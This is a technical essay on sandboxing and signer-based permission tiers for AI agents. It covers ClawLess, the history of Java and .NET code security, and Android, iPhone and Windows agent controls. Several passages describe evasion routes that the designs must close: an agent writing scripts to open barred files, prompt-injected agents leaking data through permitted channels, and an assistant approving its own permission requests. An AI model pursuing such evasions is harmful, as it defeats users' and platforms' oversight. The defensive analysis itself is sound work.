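An agent that is barred from opening a file might write a script to open it. Lu and colleagues designed ClawLess to block this workaround, among others. They assume that the agent can mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism, and that something it reads will eventually turn it malicious.

ClawLess divides the system into three scopes. The monitor enforces the policy, the agent works under it, and a sandbox inside the agent's environment holds the scripts that the agent downloads or writes. Let P(*e*, *s*) be the set of permissions that scope *s* has over an entity *e*, such as a file, a process or a network connection. Every policy must satisfy

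P(*e*, Sandbox) ⊆ P(*e*, Agent) ⊆ P(*e*, Monitor) for every *e*.

Suppose the travel agent may read the mail archive but not change it. A policy that lets one of the agent's scripts change the archive breaks that rule. An automated solver looks for such conflicts and alerts the developer.

A script gets the powers of the program that runs it, so the more trusted a scope is, the less code from strangers it should run. Lu and colleagues therefore define a permission called NoExecute, which prevents its holder from running a script, and give it to the agent for every script. The sandbox doesn't have this permission, so scripts can run only there, where they have the least access to everything else. Another permission, Visible, lets the agent refer to a credential without reading it, as the hotel script needed to do with the password.

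ClawLess enforces the policy by intercepting the agent's system calls and checking that the policy grants the permissions each call requires. For example, a Linux call that copies a file directly into a network connection requires permission both to read the file and to write to the connection. Developers can change the rules while the agent is running.

The April 2026 version of the paper reports no tests of the design, so it doesn't show whether a working system withstands attacks, how much the interception slows an agent or how many ordinary tasks the rules would block. Lu and colleagues call their policies formally verified, but the solver checks only that a written policy obeys rules like the one above, not that the monitor's code enforces it. They assume that the monitor and the hardware have no flaws, though they concede that no such software or hardware exists, and they exclude attacks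 that exploit the processor's inner workings. ClawLess is best read as a precise description of a good policy, and it is unknown whether it would hold against the agents that Lu and colleagues imagine.

### Harm through permitted channels

Even a perfect monitor would let some harm through. Lu and colleagues point out that an agent with permission to read a private file and permission to send data out can read the file and then send its contents out, and neither step breaks a fixed policy. They propose a rule that depends on what the agent has already done. Once it has read a sensitive file, it may no longer write to an outbound connection.

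The rule stops the leak, but it would also stop the travel agent from working. The agent has to read the user's passport number and then give it to an airline. Its model runs in another company's data centre, so the agent couldn't even query the model for its next step unless the policy exempted that connection, and each exemption reopens a channel through which data could leak.

A leak is possible whenever an agent can read private data and can also send data somewhere that an unauthorized person can read. A short allowlist doesn't guarantee safety, because one permitted address may serve millions of people. An agent that can reach the user's mail server can email anyone, and an attacker can have an account on an approved code-sharing site. The network control allows these connections because their destinations are approved.

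A proxy could inspect what the agent sends if it can decrypt the traffic. It might catch a passport number in plain digits, but a misled agent could spell the number out in words or spread it over several messages.

Narrowing the channel itself usually works better. The agent could get a tool that saves drafts for the user to send, or one that sends mail only to people the user has written to before, instead of a connection to the mail server. The tool acts as a small reference monitor for mail and can check things the operating system can't, such as who the recipient is. Somebody has to build such a tool for every service, and each one removes some of the convenience the user installed the agent for.

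An agent can cause harm without leaking anything. The travel agent can book the wrong week on a non-refundable fare, or overwrite a good itinerary with a bad one, using only the site and folder it needs for its work. The gym assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list did not need to break out of a restricted environment if the gym's booking service accepted the request.

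## How identity and containment are combined into tiers

A sandbox enforces whatever policy it is given. That policy can be the same for every agent or depend on who signed the agent. A platform that considers the signer can use the signer's identity for admission, ranking and recall.

### Admission, ranking and recall

Admission determines whether an agent may run, and ranking determines which permission tier it gets. Recall comes later, when something has gone wrong and the platform blocks a package or everything from one signer.

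A platform need not combine admission, ranking and recall. Microsoft's signing rule for Windows agents covers admission and recall but does not rank the signers. A company could let its employees start any agent but give unsigned ones access only to an empty folder, which is ranking without admission. A simple virus scanner performs only recall, since it lets unknown programs run and blocks those on a list of known malware. *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* (Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues, 1997) describes similar choices for the web browsers of the time. An administrator could approve a program in advance for a whole organisation, or stop a malicious website from asking users for privileges.

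The three jobs affect one another, because anyone can strip a signature from a program or replace it, as Wallach and colleagues point out. If unsigned agents had more access than agents from some signer, that signer would simply release his agent unsigned. A sensible platform therefore makes sure that

T(unsigned) ⊆ T(*s*) for every signer *s*,

where T(*s*) is again the signer's tier.

Recall breaks this condition. Once the platform blocks a fraudster, he has no permissions left in his own tier, so he gains some by deleting his signature. Blocking the hash of his package doesn't stop him, because changing one character produces a new hash. The platform could refuse all unsigned agents, and then he would need a new certificate. Otherwise, it has to limit the unsigned tier to permissions it could safely give a known fraudster.

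### The rule as an intersection

The developer, the platform owner, the user and whoever configures the sandbox all have a say in what an agent may do. The rule so far has counted only the signer's tier T(*s*) and the environment's limits E. Let R be the operations that the agent's package requests and U the operations that the user has granted. The allowed operations are then

A = R ∩ T(*s*) ∩ U ∩ E.

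An operation has to be in all four sets. Each party can remove permissions, but nobody can restore what another party has removed.

Take three tiers for the travel agent. An unsigned agent may read the folder of trip documents. An agent from a verified developer, whose legal name a certification authority has checked, may also read mail and send it. An allowlisted signer is a company that the platform owner has approved by name, and its agent may perform all five operations in this illustrative table:

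| Operation | In R | In U | In E | Unsigned | Verified developer | Allowlisted signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the trips folder | yes | yes | yes | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Read mail | yes | yes | yes | refused (tier) | allowed | allowed |
| Pay for a ticket, up to 500 dollars | yes | yes | yes | refused (tier) | refused (tier) | allowed |
| Send mail as the user | yes | no | yes | refused (tier, user) | refused (user) | refused (user) |
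| Open the password store | yes | yes | no | refused (tier, environment) | refused (tier, environment) | refused (environment) |

The user wants to see every email before it goes out, so she has not granted the fourth operation. Even an allowlisted agent can therefore only write drafts. Three parties have been careless about the password store. The developer requested access to it, the platform owner included that access in the top tier, and the user agreed because she thought the agent needed her airline login. The agent still cannot open the store because the sandbox has no access to it.

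If an agent's signer moves up from the tier of *r* to the tier of *s*, the agent gains

(T(*s*) \ T(*r*)) ∩ R ∩ U ∩ E,

which means whatever the higher tier adds, minus anything that the other three sets exclude. In the table this comes to one operation at each step. A better signature is therefore worth most when the user and the sandbox are permissive, and a mistake about the signer is also most costly then.

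The user's grant, U, has to include standing permissions, such as allowing the agent to pay for anything on this trip until Friday. If U consisted only of her answers to a prompt before every action, a trusted signature would not reduce the number of prompts she sees, and reducing prompts was the main reason for ranking signers.

Agent developers have not settled on a common way to write such rules. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, find existing schemes hard to compare because they lack a shared formal basis. Two of their examples are Progent, where the user can update the policy through prompts, and Conseca, which divides the work between two agents. They propose assessing a system on its completeness, meaning that it behaves as it should when nobody is attacking it, and on its security under attack. An intersection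 favours security because adding another set to the formula can never permit a new operation, but it can easily stop an honest agent from finishing its work.

### From ActiveX to mobile Java

Web pages began to carry small programs in the mid-1990s, and Microsoft and Sun controlled them in opposite ways. Microsoft's ActiveX relied on signatures. Internet Explorer showed the user the publisher's name, and if the user accepted, the program ran as ordinary Windows code with all the user's permissions.

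Sun's first Java applets relied on the sandbox. According to Wallach and colleagues, an applet could not open any file and could connect only to the machine it came from, no matter who wrote it. A hostile author could do far less with an applet than with a signed ActiveX program, but even an honest company could not write a word processor as an applet, because the applet could not save documents.

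Adding a sandbox to ActiveX later would have been hard. In *Java Security*, Gong (1997) considered it almost impossible to retrofit a system like Windows, where programs typically had direct access to system resources, with protection they could not bypass. Gong worked for Sun's Java division and had a rival product to promote, but the difficulty was real. Microsoft is attempting much the same retrofit with MXC.

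Java 1.1 introduced signed applets. If the user's computer trusted the signer's key, the applet ran outside the sandbox with the same access as a program on the user's own disk. Other applets stayed in the sandbox. Trusted applets therefore had full access, as in ActiveX, and Java offered no level in between. A trusted game that only needed to save a high score could also read the user's private files.

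OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from the project that develops Java, describes a further problem with full access. Java's libraries were expanding fast, and version 1.1 alone added database connections and calls to programs on other machines. Trusted code could use these new features automatically. A tier that allows everything therefore gains permissions with each release of the platform, even if nobody reconsiders which signers belong in it.

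Java 1.2, later known as Java 2, came close to the rule in the formula. In *Implementing Protection Domains in the Java Development Kit 1.2*, Gong and Schemers describe a policy, written by the user or an administrator, that grants code permissions based on the web address or folder it came from and the keys that signed it. In their sample policy, any code from one web page, signed or not, may read and write files in a temporary folder and connect to Sun's machines. Code from a folder on the user's disk that carries the user's own signature may read, write and delete anything in the user's home directory. If the user started them in the new way, programs on the local disk no longer had full access automatically.

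A program could carry several signatures, and it received all the permissions granted to each signer's key. Wallach and colleagues mention an alternative, using only the signer about whom the user feels most strongly. Adding permissions makes sense if each signature is an endorsement, but it means that a second signature can never reduce access, so a signer cannot use one to warn people about a program.

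Mobile phones got a simpler version in MIDP 2.0, a 2002 standard for Java programs on small devices. The phone followed a program's certificates back to a root certificate, and the root determined the program's protection domain, a named set of permissions. Phones typically had separate domains for the manufacturer, the network operator, identified third parties and unsigned programs. The program listed the permissions it needed, which correspond to R in the formula.

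Each domain in MIDP 2.0 granted a permission either outright or subject to the user's consent, which could cover a single use, last as long as the program was running, or be permanent. The signer's identity therefore affected both what a program could do and how often the phone interrupted the user. This is a practical way to address the problem with prompts, because a travel-booking agent from an unknown developer could ask before every payment while an allowlisted one asked only once.

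### Stack inspection

Each piece of code has a tier, but a single action usually involves several pieces. An unsigned applet that is not allowed to read files can call a trusted library that is. If Java checked only the library's permissions, the applet could read any of the library's accessible files through it. Microsoft's *Code Access Security* calls this a luring attack, and it is another case of the confused deputy.

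Java's defence relied on the call stack, the runtime's record of which code has called which and is still waiting for the result. Each call adds an entry, known as a frame. Java knew which protection domain the code in each frame belonged to. Consider an applet that asks a trusted charting library to plot the user's tax file:

1. The applet calls the library's plotting function and gives it the name of the file.
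2. The library calls the system code that opens files.
3. Before it opens anything, the system code asks a component called the access controller whether this read is permitted.
4. The access controller starts at the newest frame, which belongs to the system code. System code has every permission, so the search continues.
5. The next frame belongs to the library, which may read files.
6. The access controller reaches the applet's frame. The applet may not read this file, so the controller raises an error and the file stays closed.

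Number the frames from 1, the oldest, to *n*, the newest, and let Pᵢ be the permissions of the code in frame *i*. The permissions in force at the time of the check are

P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.

Intersecting the permissions prevents the applet from gaining permissions by calling more powerful code. Trusted code also loses its extra permissions while it is calling less trusted code. If the applet starts a second thread (a separate line of execution), Java also counts the callers in the first thread, so the applet can't remove them from the check by starting a thread.

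Some honest programs need an exception. Mullan and Buckley (2024), in *JEP 486*, give the case of a program that may not read files but uses Java's date and time functions. To answer it, the Java library has to read its own time-zone file, and under the plain intersection it could not. The library could therefore mark its frame as privileged, through a call that was named `beginPrivileged` in the original design. The access controller checks the privileged frame and then stops searching. If *k* is the newest privileged frame, the permissions in force are

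Pₖ ∩ Pₖ₊₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.

The permission check now ignores the older callers. The library still cannot exceed its own permissions, and any less trusted code it then calls can still cause a refusal. But the library's code must prevent callers from misusing its permissions. The time-zone lookup is safe because the library chooses the file. If the charting library made the same privileged call and then opened whatever file the applet named, the applet could read the tax file.

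Wallach and Felten (1998), in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*, report that software makers handled one case differently. When the search reached the oldest frame without finding either a privileged frame or one that lacked the permission, Sun and Microsoft allowed the operation, while Netscape, which required code to enable the privilege explicitly, refused it. Wallach and Felten also translated the method into a formal logic, in which a frame speaks for its code and the code speaks for its signer. They proved that the procedure never grants access without a valid chain of authority, but only conjectured that it grants access whenever such a chain exists, so it might refuse some legitimate requests.

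All these mechanisms ran inside a single process for speed. Wallach and colleagues measured a call between two Windows processes at 230 microseconds and a call within one process at 0.2 microseconds. Their Java test programs crossed a boundary between more and less trusted code about 30,000 times per second of processor time. They estimated that separate processes would have made these programs seven to nine times slower.

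### Why Java and .NET gave it up

OpenJDK deprecated the Security Manager, the part of Java that enforced these policies, in 2021, and Java 24 permanently disabled it. It had been off by default for ordinary programs, and very few developers turned it on. Mullan and Buckley add that most applications that did use it blindly granted every permission to their own code.

The policies were hard to write. The Security Manager blocked anything the policy didn't grant, so a developer who only wanted to restrict which files a program could read also had to work out and grant every other permission the program needed. Stack inspection made this worse because it required every caller to have the permission. A program therefore often had to hold the permissions of each library it used, even if it didn't need them itself. A library's author could avoid this with privileged calls, but OpenJDK judged the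 coding rules too complicated to interest most developers.

The Security Manager also made a lot of work for Java's own maintainers. More than 1,000 library methods had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges. The maintainers had to review every change to these methods, for a feature that hardly anyone used. The Security Manager also did little against the attacks that had become common. By OpenJDK's count, it could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses of 2020.

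Firmstone objected to the decision in *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, citing the principle of least privilege. Another developer complained that relying on operating-system controls would destroy his application's platform independence, the reason his company had written it in Java 20 years earlier. Bateman (2024), in *New candidate JEP*, replied that developers could intercept the relevant calls by other means. The developer's concern was reasonable, since a container policy may not work the same way on every operating system, as a Java policy did.

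Microsoft's .NET programming platform had a similar system, Code Access Security. It set a program's permissions by its origin and publisher, and it inspected the stack. Dai (2009) explains in *Exploring the .NET Framework 4 Security Model* why Microsoft dropped the machine-wide policy. Several levels of policy applied at once, and .NET granted only the permissions they all allowed, so a program could end up with fewer than anyone intended. Some programs stopped working when their users moved them to a network folder. The policy didn't apply to programs written outside .NET, so a hostile author could avoid it by choosing another programming language.

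Code with intermediate permissions was a particular weakness. Its developers had seldom hardened it against attack, yet less trusted code in the same process could call it freely. Dai doubted that anyone could check every combination of calls between the levels. After years of graded permissions, Microsoft switched to a system that allowed only two sets in each sandbox, full trust and one restricted set. This resembled the two levels of Java 1.1, except that the program hosting the sandbox chose the restricted set.

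Microsoft's *Is CAS dead in .NET 4* said that only the policy system of Code Access Security (CAS) had been removed and that sandboxing inside a process was still supported. Web hosting companies had used restricted permissions to keep their customers' sites apart on a shared server, but Microsoft soon announced that this did not guarantee isolation and recommended a separate low-privilege process for each site. ITPro Today's *ASP.NET Partial Trust Applications* dates the announcement to June 2012. Microsoft's documentation now warns developers not to use CAS to enforce boundaries based on a program's origin or identity, and the company will not fix flaws that let a program escape CAS restrictions.

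### Do these reasons apply to agents?

That warning concerns a mechanism that separated programs inside one process, so it doesn't rule out identity-based tiers for agents. Microsoft recommended isolation by the operating system instead, as did Mullan and Buckley, and MXC and similar sandboxes provide it. The old objection about speed no longer holds either, because an agent usually waits seconds for its model between actions. If it made 100 calls a minute to another process, they would take 23 milliseconds in total at the 1997 figure of 230 microseconds each.

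However, the same weakness exists inside the agent. A model reads the user's request, an email and a web page as one stream of text, with no stack frames separating them. When an email misleads an allowlisted agent, the email's author does not appear in any call stack. Skills, the packages of instructions that agents load, can also mix text from different sources.

A strict equivalent of stack inspection would intersect the agent's permissions with those of everyone whose text it has read. This would be safe but close to useless, because one web page by an unknown author would reduce the agent to the lowest tier. The platform would then need an equivalent of the privileged call, such as a payment tool that accepts only a booking the user has selected on the screen. Text in an email could not determine the hotel, much as an applet cannot determine the time-zone file. Each tool of this kind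 would need the same review as Java's privileged code.

Mullan and Buckley observe that most modern threats involve malicious data, which the Security Manager was badly equipped to stop. This criticism applies fully to agents, because prompt injection is malicious data.

A sandbox run by the operating system reduces complexity by checking requests at a few points, so nobody has to add checks to a thousand library methods. But a developer who could not list everything a fixed program needed will find it even harder to do so for an agent that writes new code for each task. Tiers help because the platform owner can write three or four sets of permissions once and test them properly.

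Ready-made permission sets are not enough if the widest one is the default. Microsoft's web platform ASP.NET came with several trust levels, including a "medium" one for shared servers. CODE Magazine's *Never Write an Insecure ASP.NET Application Ever Again* criticised Microsoft for making full trust the default and said that developers often did not use the restricted levels. Browsers, by contrast, imposed the applet sandbox on every unsigned applet, and phones now restrict every app by default.

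Operators of agent platforms should therefore expect few developers to use a sandbox that is off by default. They should also track how many agents reach the top tier. If the lower tiers keep stopping honest agents partway through their work, developers will press for allowlisting, just as Java developers granted themselves every permission, and soon so many agents will be in the top tier that the tiers will barely distinguish between them.

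## Signer-based permissions on phones and PCs, from apps to agents

Android and iOS put every app in a sandbox that its developer cannot switch off, which avoids the mistake that made Java's restrictions irrelevant. Both also base certain permissions partly on who signed the app. Google has now extended Android's system to agents. Microsoft also requires agents that integrate with Windows to be signed, but the signature has a much smaller role there.

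### How Android confines and identifies an app

Suppose a travel company publishes an ordinary Android app, with no AI model in it.

1. The company signs the package with its private key. According to Google's *Define a custom app permission*, no certification authority has to vouch for the certificate, and developers typically sign their own.
2. Android gives the app its own user ID. Unix systems use these numbers to keep people who share a computer out of each other's files, and Android uses them to separate apps. The travel app can open its own files but not the banking app's.
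3. The app runs in its own process and sends requests to other apps through a system channel called Binder. A guide for Android's own developers, which the Android distribution AICP reproduces, starts from the premise that no app's code is trustworthy. The component that receives a request therefore has to check the sender's permissions. The kernel supplies the sender's user ID, so an app cannot pose as another one.
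4. The package lists the permissions the app wants. Android grants or refuses each one according to its protection level.
5. When the company releases an update, Android installs it over the old version only if the same key signed it, or if the old key has endorsed a new one. The update keeps the app's data and permissions.

Google says the purpose of these certificates is to distinguish app authors. They let the phone recognise that two packages come from the same author, but they don't establish who the author is. A fraudster who puts an airline's name on his own certificate still cannot replace the airline's app on someone's phone, because the key is different. (Google's developer verification programme, which a later section covers, adds a check on names.)

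### Protection levels

Each Android permission has a protection level that determines which apps can get it. The examples below come mostly from *Manifest.permission*, Google's official list.

| Level | Which apps can get the permission | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | any app that requests it, at installation | opening network connections |
| Dangerous | any app that requests it, if the user agrees | reading the list of accounts on the phone |
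| Signature | apps with the same certificate as the app or system that defined the permission | connecting to the content restriction service |
| Privileged | apps that the manufacturer preinstalled and listed for this permission | clearing every app's cached files |
| Known signer | apps whose certificate is on a list attached to the permission | overriding Wi-Fi settings |

Y-Security's *Android Platform APIs*, a guide for security testers, describes normal permissions as posing minimal risk to other apps, the user and the system. Network access is one of these permissions, so any app that asks for it can send data out. In practice, Android prevents leaks mainly through the permissions that protect private data. Once the user lets an app read something, little stops the app from sending it elsewhere.

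At the signature level, a shared key can replace the user's consent. Since Android 6.0, for example, an app with the same signature as the app managing an account can read information about that account without the usual permission. A company can also define its own permissions and reserve them for its other apps.

The privileged level depends on where an app is installed as well as who made it. Android's compatibility rules for manufacturers, as the phone company Unplugged reproduces them, restrict privileged permissions to apps preinstalled in certain system folders. The manufacturer must also list which of these permissions each app gets, so preinstalling an app doesn't automatically grant it all of them.

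Google added the known-signer level in Android 12. It lets whoever defines a permission attach certificate hashes to it, and Android grants the permission to apps from those signers, even if the apps are installed after the phone leaves the factory. A change in the copy of the Android source code published by e Foundation, which makes a variant of Android, shows how this works for Wi-Fi. Two permissions to manage and override Wi-Fi settings had been open to apps that met the signature or privileged condition, and the change added a list of known Wi-Fi signers as a third way to qualify. An app needs to satisfy only one of the conditions, so adding a level can only widen access, as was also true of signatures in Java.

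Android mostly keeps separate lists of signers for separate permissions, whereas the rule under examination ranks signers in a single order. A company on the Wi-Fi list still has to ask the user before its app can use the camera, just like an unknown developer. The closest thing to a general top tier is the platform key, which signs the operating system's own components and qualifies an app for every signature-level permission the system defines. A later section describes what happened when some manufacturers' platform keys leaked.

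Android also grants some permissions based on an app's role. One of them lets an assistant perform actions inside other apps, and for now Android grants it only to the assistant the user has selected.

### Apple's entitlements

Apple's system is more centralised. An iPhone runs third-party code only if the code's signature traces back to Apple. Developers join Apple's programme, where Apple checks their identity and issues them a certificate. Every app runs in the same basic sandbox, with its own storage and no direct access to other apps' files.

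An app may need an entitlement, a named right written into its signature, to do anything beyond the sandbox's defaults. Apple controls entitlements through a provisioning profile, a document it signs for the developer that names the app and the entitlements the app may use. The developer puts the entitlements into the package before signing it, so if someone later adds another, the signature no longer matches. When the app requests a protected feature from a system service, the service checks the signed package for the entitlement.

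Entitlements fall into roughly three groups. Any enrolled developer can switch on some, such as access to Apple's health database. Developers must apply to Apple separately for others, such as appearing on a CarPlay screen or sending critical alerts, which sound even when the phone is on silent. Apple reserves a third group for its own software.

This matches the formula from the previous section, A = R ∩ T(*s*) ∩ U ∩ E, quite closely. R is the set of entitlements the developer signs into the app, and T(*s*) is what Apple authorises. U is the user's answers, since an app with the health entitlement must still ask her before reading her records. The sandbox provides E.

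However, Apple's T depends on the app as well as the signer. A developer might get CarPlay access for a navigation app but could not expect it for a game. Apple can make this distinction because it reviews each app for its store and can tell what it is for.

Macs have looser rules. Developers can distribute Mac apps outside Apple's store, and those apps need not use the sandbox.

### AppFunctions

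Google offers agents two ways to use other apps on Android, AppFunctions and Computer Control. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes AppFunctions as keeping the app's developer in control. With Computer Control, the assistant that came with the phone is in control.

An AppFunction is an operation that an app's developer makes available to agents, such as creating a calendar event or searching email. The developer marks the function in the code, and Google's tools generate a description of it that Android stores in an index. An agent searches the index, chooses a function and supplies the inputs. In an example from Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, a user asks an agent to add the ingredients of a noodle recipe in Lisa's email to a shopping list. The agent calls the email app's search function, picks out the ingredients and calls a function in the shopping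 app to add them.

Google's engineers have changed the rules for EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS, the permission callers need, several times. At first, only preinstalled apps in the assistant role could have it. A later change, which e Foundation also publishes, opened it to all privileged system apps. Liao's *Merge "Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission" into main* then lowered the level to normal, but required the caller to be on an allowlist on the device and let the user approve or refuse its calls. Advani's *Revert "Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS per..."* undid this after an automated monitor flagged a bug. But Google's current reference lists the level as normal and describes an allowlist that Android checks when the agent makes a call, so Google evidently restored the change.

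The word "normal" is misleading here because any app can hold the permission, but only apps on the allowlist can use it.

Two independent readings of Android's published source code give the details. utzcoz (2026) traced both frameworks through the code in March, and AOSP Books' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, an unofficial guide, quotes many of the same passages. When an agent calls a function, Android works through these checks:

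1. It confirms that the agent's user ID belongs to the package the agent claims to be.
2. On a work phone, it checks the employer's policy.
3. It checks that the agent has the permission and is on the allowlist, where an entry normally pairs a package name with a signing certificate.
4. It looks up whether this agent has access to this particular app.
5. It checks that the function is switched on.
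6. It passes the request to the target app, together with the agent's name and signing information, so the app can apply rules of its own.

Let L be the allowlist, G the set of pairs of agents and apps with access, and F(*t*) the functions that app *t* has declared and left on. Agent *a* may call function *f* in app *t* only if

*a* ∈ L, (*a*, *t*) ∈ G and *f* ∈ F(*t*).

A different party controls each of these. The system's configuration determines L, apart from a permanent entry for Android's command shell and an override for testing. The target app's developer determines F(*t*). The user has the most control over G, because her explicit choice overrides one made by an administrator or through a developer's tools. The manufacturer can also grant access in advance through a file on the phone, which applies unless someone has refused it.

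The phone receives the main part of the allowlist as a setting from a server, and Android reloads the setting whenever it changes. Whoever controls the setting can therefore add an agent, or remove one that has caused harm, without updating the operating system.

An early version also had a higher tier. The e Foundation's copy of the code describes a permission for trusted system apps in a role with special privacy obligations. Other developers' apps could refuse calls from ordinary agents but not from these system apps. The checks that utzcoz traced use only one permission.

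There is little practical experience with any of this so far. In May 2026, Google was still testing the connection between AppFunctions and its AI assistant Gemini in a private preview, and only a limited number of apps and system agents could use the whole process.

### Computer Control

Most apps do not declare any functions for agents, so Computer Control lets an assistant operate them through their ordinary screens. Google's *Android Computer Control* gives the example of ordering a small tea for pickup at the user's favourite café. The assistant requests a session, naming up to six target apps, and Android asks the user for permission. The apps then run on a virtual display, separate from the screen she is using. The assistant takes screenshots, works out what to do next, and sends taps, swipes and text. It can hand control to the user, for instance to confirm a payment, and she can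 also ask to take over.

According to AOSP Books, the assistant can use both pictures of the screen and a structured description that gives the position and label of each element.

The earliest public account of the signing requirement was Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025), which examined pre-release code in October. It reported that an assistant needs a permission called ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL, that only apps with an allowlisted signing certificate can hold it, and that the user must also approve, either for one session or for all future ones. The permission certainly existed, because Pal (2025) had already used it in May in a change to Google's own code, *Allow VDM mirror display creation with ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL permission*.

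The source code from March 2026 confirms the report. utzcoz found that the permission's level is set to "internal" plus "known signer". An internal permission is granted only under the conditions attached to it, so an app cannot qualify for this one simply by sharing the system's signature. The code also contains the consent dialog, with options to allow once, always allow or refuse.

Google's current guide instead limits Computer Control to assistants that the manufacturer has preloaded, and calls the permission privileged. A preloaded assistant whose certificate is on the list could meet both conditions. An assistant that the user downloads could qualify under the known-signer rule if its certificate were listed, but not under Google's guide. The code that utzcoz read also allows five sessions at once, while the guide allows one. Google still describes Computer Control as an upcoming API,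 so the details may well change. The safest reading is that the certificate check is the mechanism found in the code, and preinstallation is Google's stated policy.

Ramin's *Implement ComputerControl Activity policy* describes three policy settings that determine which apps an assistant can open during a session. Under the strict policy, the assistant can open only the apps it named. The relaxed policy also allows apps that have no icon for the user to tap. With no policy, the assistant can open everything except the permission controller, the part of Android that displays permission requests. This exception is essential because an assistant that could operate those screens could approve its own requests.

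The assistant also must not be able to alter the controls on a session. e Foundation's *Move the core computer control logic to system server*, a change to Android's code, moved the main control logic into the process that runs Android's core services and left the assistant with a small set of safe operations. This satisfies one of the conditions for a reference monitor, that the program it restricts cannot alter it.

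Computer Control still changes what Android's separation of apps achieves. Let P(*a*) be the permissions that assistant *a* holds itself, and S(*t*) everything a person could do by hand in app *t*. In a session with apps *t*₁ to *t*ₖ, the assistant can reach

P(*a*) ∪ S(*t*₁) ∪ … ∪ S(*t*ₖ), with *k* ≤ 6 under Google's guide.

The assistant may lack permission to read the user's contacts, for example, but it can read them off the screen if the contacts app is among the targets. It can also use the airline app's saved login and card, because the airline app itself contacts the airline. The usual barrier between apps still stops the assistant from opening the airline app's files, but it no longer needs to open them.

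The airline has less say in this than with AppFunctions. The assistant and the user choose the target apps, and they can choose the airline's app without its developers changing anything. Employers also had less say in the version that utzcoz read, because Computer Control, unlike AppFunctions, did not follow company policies for work phones.

Google may also expand what approved assistants can do. In the pre-release code from 2025, a session could start only while the phone was unlocked, though its virtual display could remain usable after the phone locked again. Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) reported signs in July that trusted apps may soon be able to see and control a locked phone's screen. Google may never release this feature. If it does, signers already on the list could gain a power nobody considered when approving them, just as trusted Java code gained powers whenever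 the libraries grew.

### Windows agents

On Windows, an agent's access depends mainly on the account it uses. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes how this works in the preview as of December 2025. Once an administrator turns on agent features for the whole PC, Windows can create a separate account for each agent and a workspace, a contained session with its own desktop. Permissions given to one agent do not extend to another.

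Agents can also use connectors, which are small programs that link them to apps and system tools. In newer preview versions, Windows runs registered connectors inside the workspace by default and asks the user before letting an agent use them.

Microsoft says that an agent must never have more rights than the user who started it, and must not have administrative rights. Its permissions should be granular, specific and limited in time. The preview did not yet meet that standard for files. For each agent, the user could always allow access, be asked each time, or never allow it, but the choice applied to six folders together (Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos). Letting a travel-planning agent read one itinerary in Documents would also give it read and write access to any tax returns stored there. In earlier preview versions, the user could limit access to these folders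 only by turning off agent features altogether.

Microsoft's signing rule for Windows agents covers only whether an agent is admitted or recalled. Microsoft lists certificate checks and antivirus software among the ways to block a bad agent. Its published principles do not give an agent more access for being signed, even by a better-known company.

Let G be what the user has granted to the agent, and C what is open to every account on the PC. For an agent that integrates with Windows, the access to files is roughly

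A(*s*) = G ∪ C if Windows trusts signer *s*, and nothing otherwise.

A famous software company and a newly approved developer start with the same access, and the user can give either of them more.

The words "integrate with Windows" don't cover every agent. A developer can also put an AI model into an ordinary desktop program, which normally runs under the user's own account and can open any file the user can. Windows may warn the user if the program is unsigned, but the user can usually run it anyway. An unsigned agent could then have more access than a signed one in a workspace, which violates the condition from the previous section. A fraudster would therefore have little reason to use the workspace. Microsoft Execution Containers could confine the fraudster's program, but only if whoever launches it uses them. On a phone, a fraudster can't avoid the sandbox this way because it applies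 to every app.

### Comparison by platform

| Platform | Identity it checks | Who approves | What the highest tier adds | Limits that still apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps | whoever holds the signing key | platform owner or manufacturer for restricted permissions; user for dangerous ones | system functions closed to ordinary apps | separate user ID and process |
| Android AppFunctions | the agent's package name and certificate | whoever controls the allowlist, then normally the user for each target app | calling functions in other apps | only functions that the target app offers; company policy |
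| Android Computer Control | the assistant's certificate; Google's guide also requires preinstallation | Google or the manufacturer, then the user | seeing and operating other apps' screens | the session's app policy; no access to permission screens |
| iPhone apps | a developer enrolled with Apple | Apple, then the user for personal data | special features such as CarPlay | common sandbox; only the entitlements in the signed package |
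| Windows agents | the agent's signer | a source that Windows trusts; user for access to files | nothing, since signed agents have no ranking | the user's own rights; separate account and workspace |

Only Computer Control comes close to the strong form of the rule under examination, in which approval of the signer gives an agent a broad power that other agents lack. Even there, its approval list has a single level, and the user makes the final decision. Being on the list makes a very large difference to what an agent can do, so the choice of who belongs on it has large commercial consequences. The European Commission's July 2026 order on Android, covered in a later section, concerns that choice.

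### What carries over from apps to agents

The basic mechanisms of signer-based permissions work for agents without much change because they don't depend on how a program chooses its actions. A phone can check an agent's signature, require its updates to be signed with the same key, and keep it out of other apps' files, as it does for any other app. It can also remove an agent from an allowlist.

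App review is harder to carry over to agents. A review of an ordinary app stays mostly valid until the next update. It is never completely reliable, because an app can change its behaviour on instructions from its developer's server or hide code from the reviewer. But an honest developer's app has a limited set of behaviours that the developer chose in advance.

An agent's behaviour depends on what it reads after it is reviewed. If an agent can call 20 AppFunctions and a task takes five calls, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences, before counting the different inputs to each function. A reviewer can test only some common sequences and some known attacks.

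It is also harder to check permissions against an agent's purpose than against an app's. Users can judge that a map app needs their location and a torch app does not, and Apple can judge that a navigation app belongs on a car's screen. A general assistant might have a good reason to use almost anything, depending on the request. Android's per-session approval partly solves this, because the user can compare the target apps with the task she has just set and notice, for example, that a grocery order has no obvious need for her banking app. If she chooses "always allow", she is no longer prompted to make that comparison.

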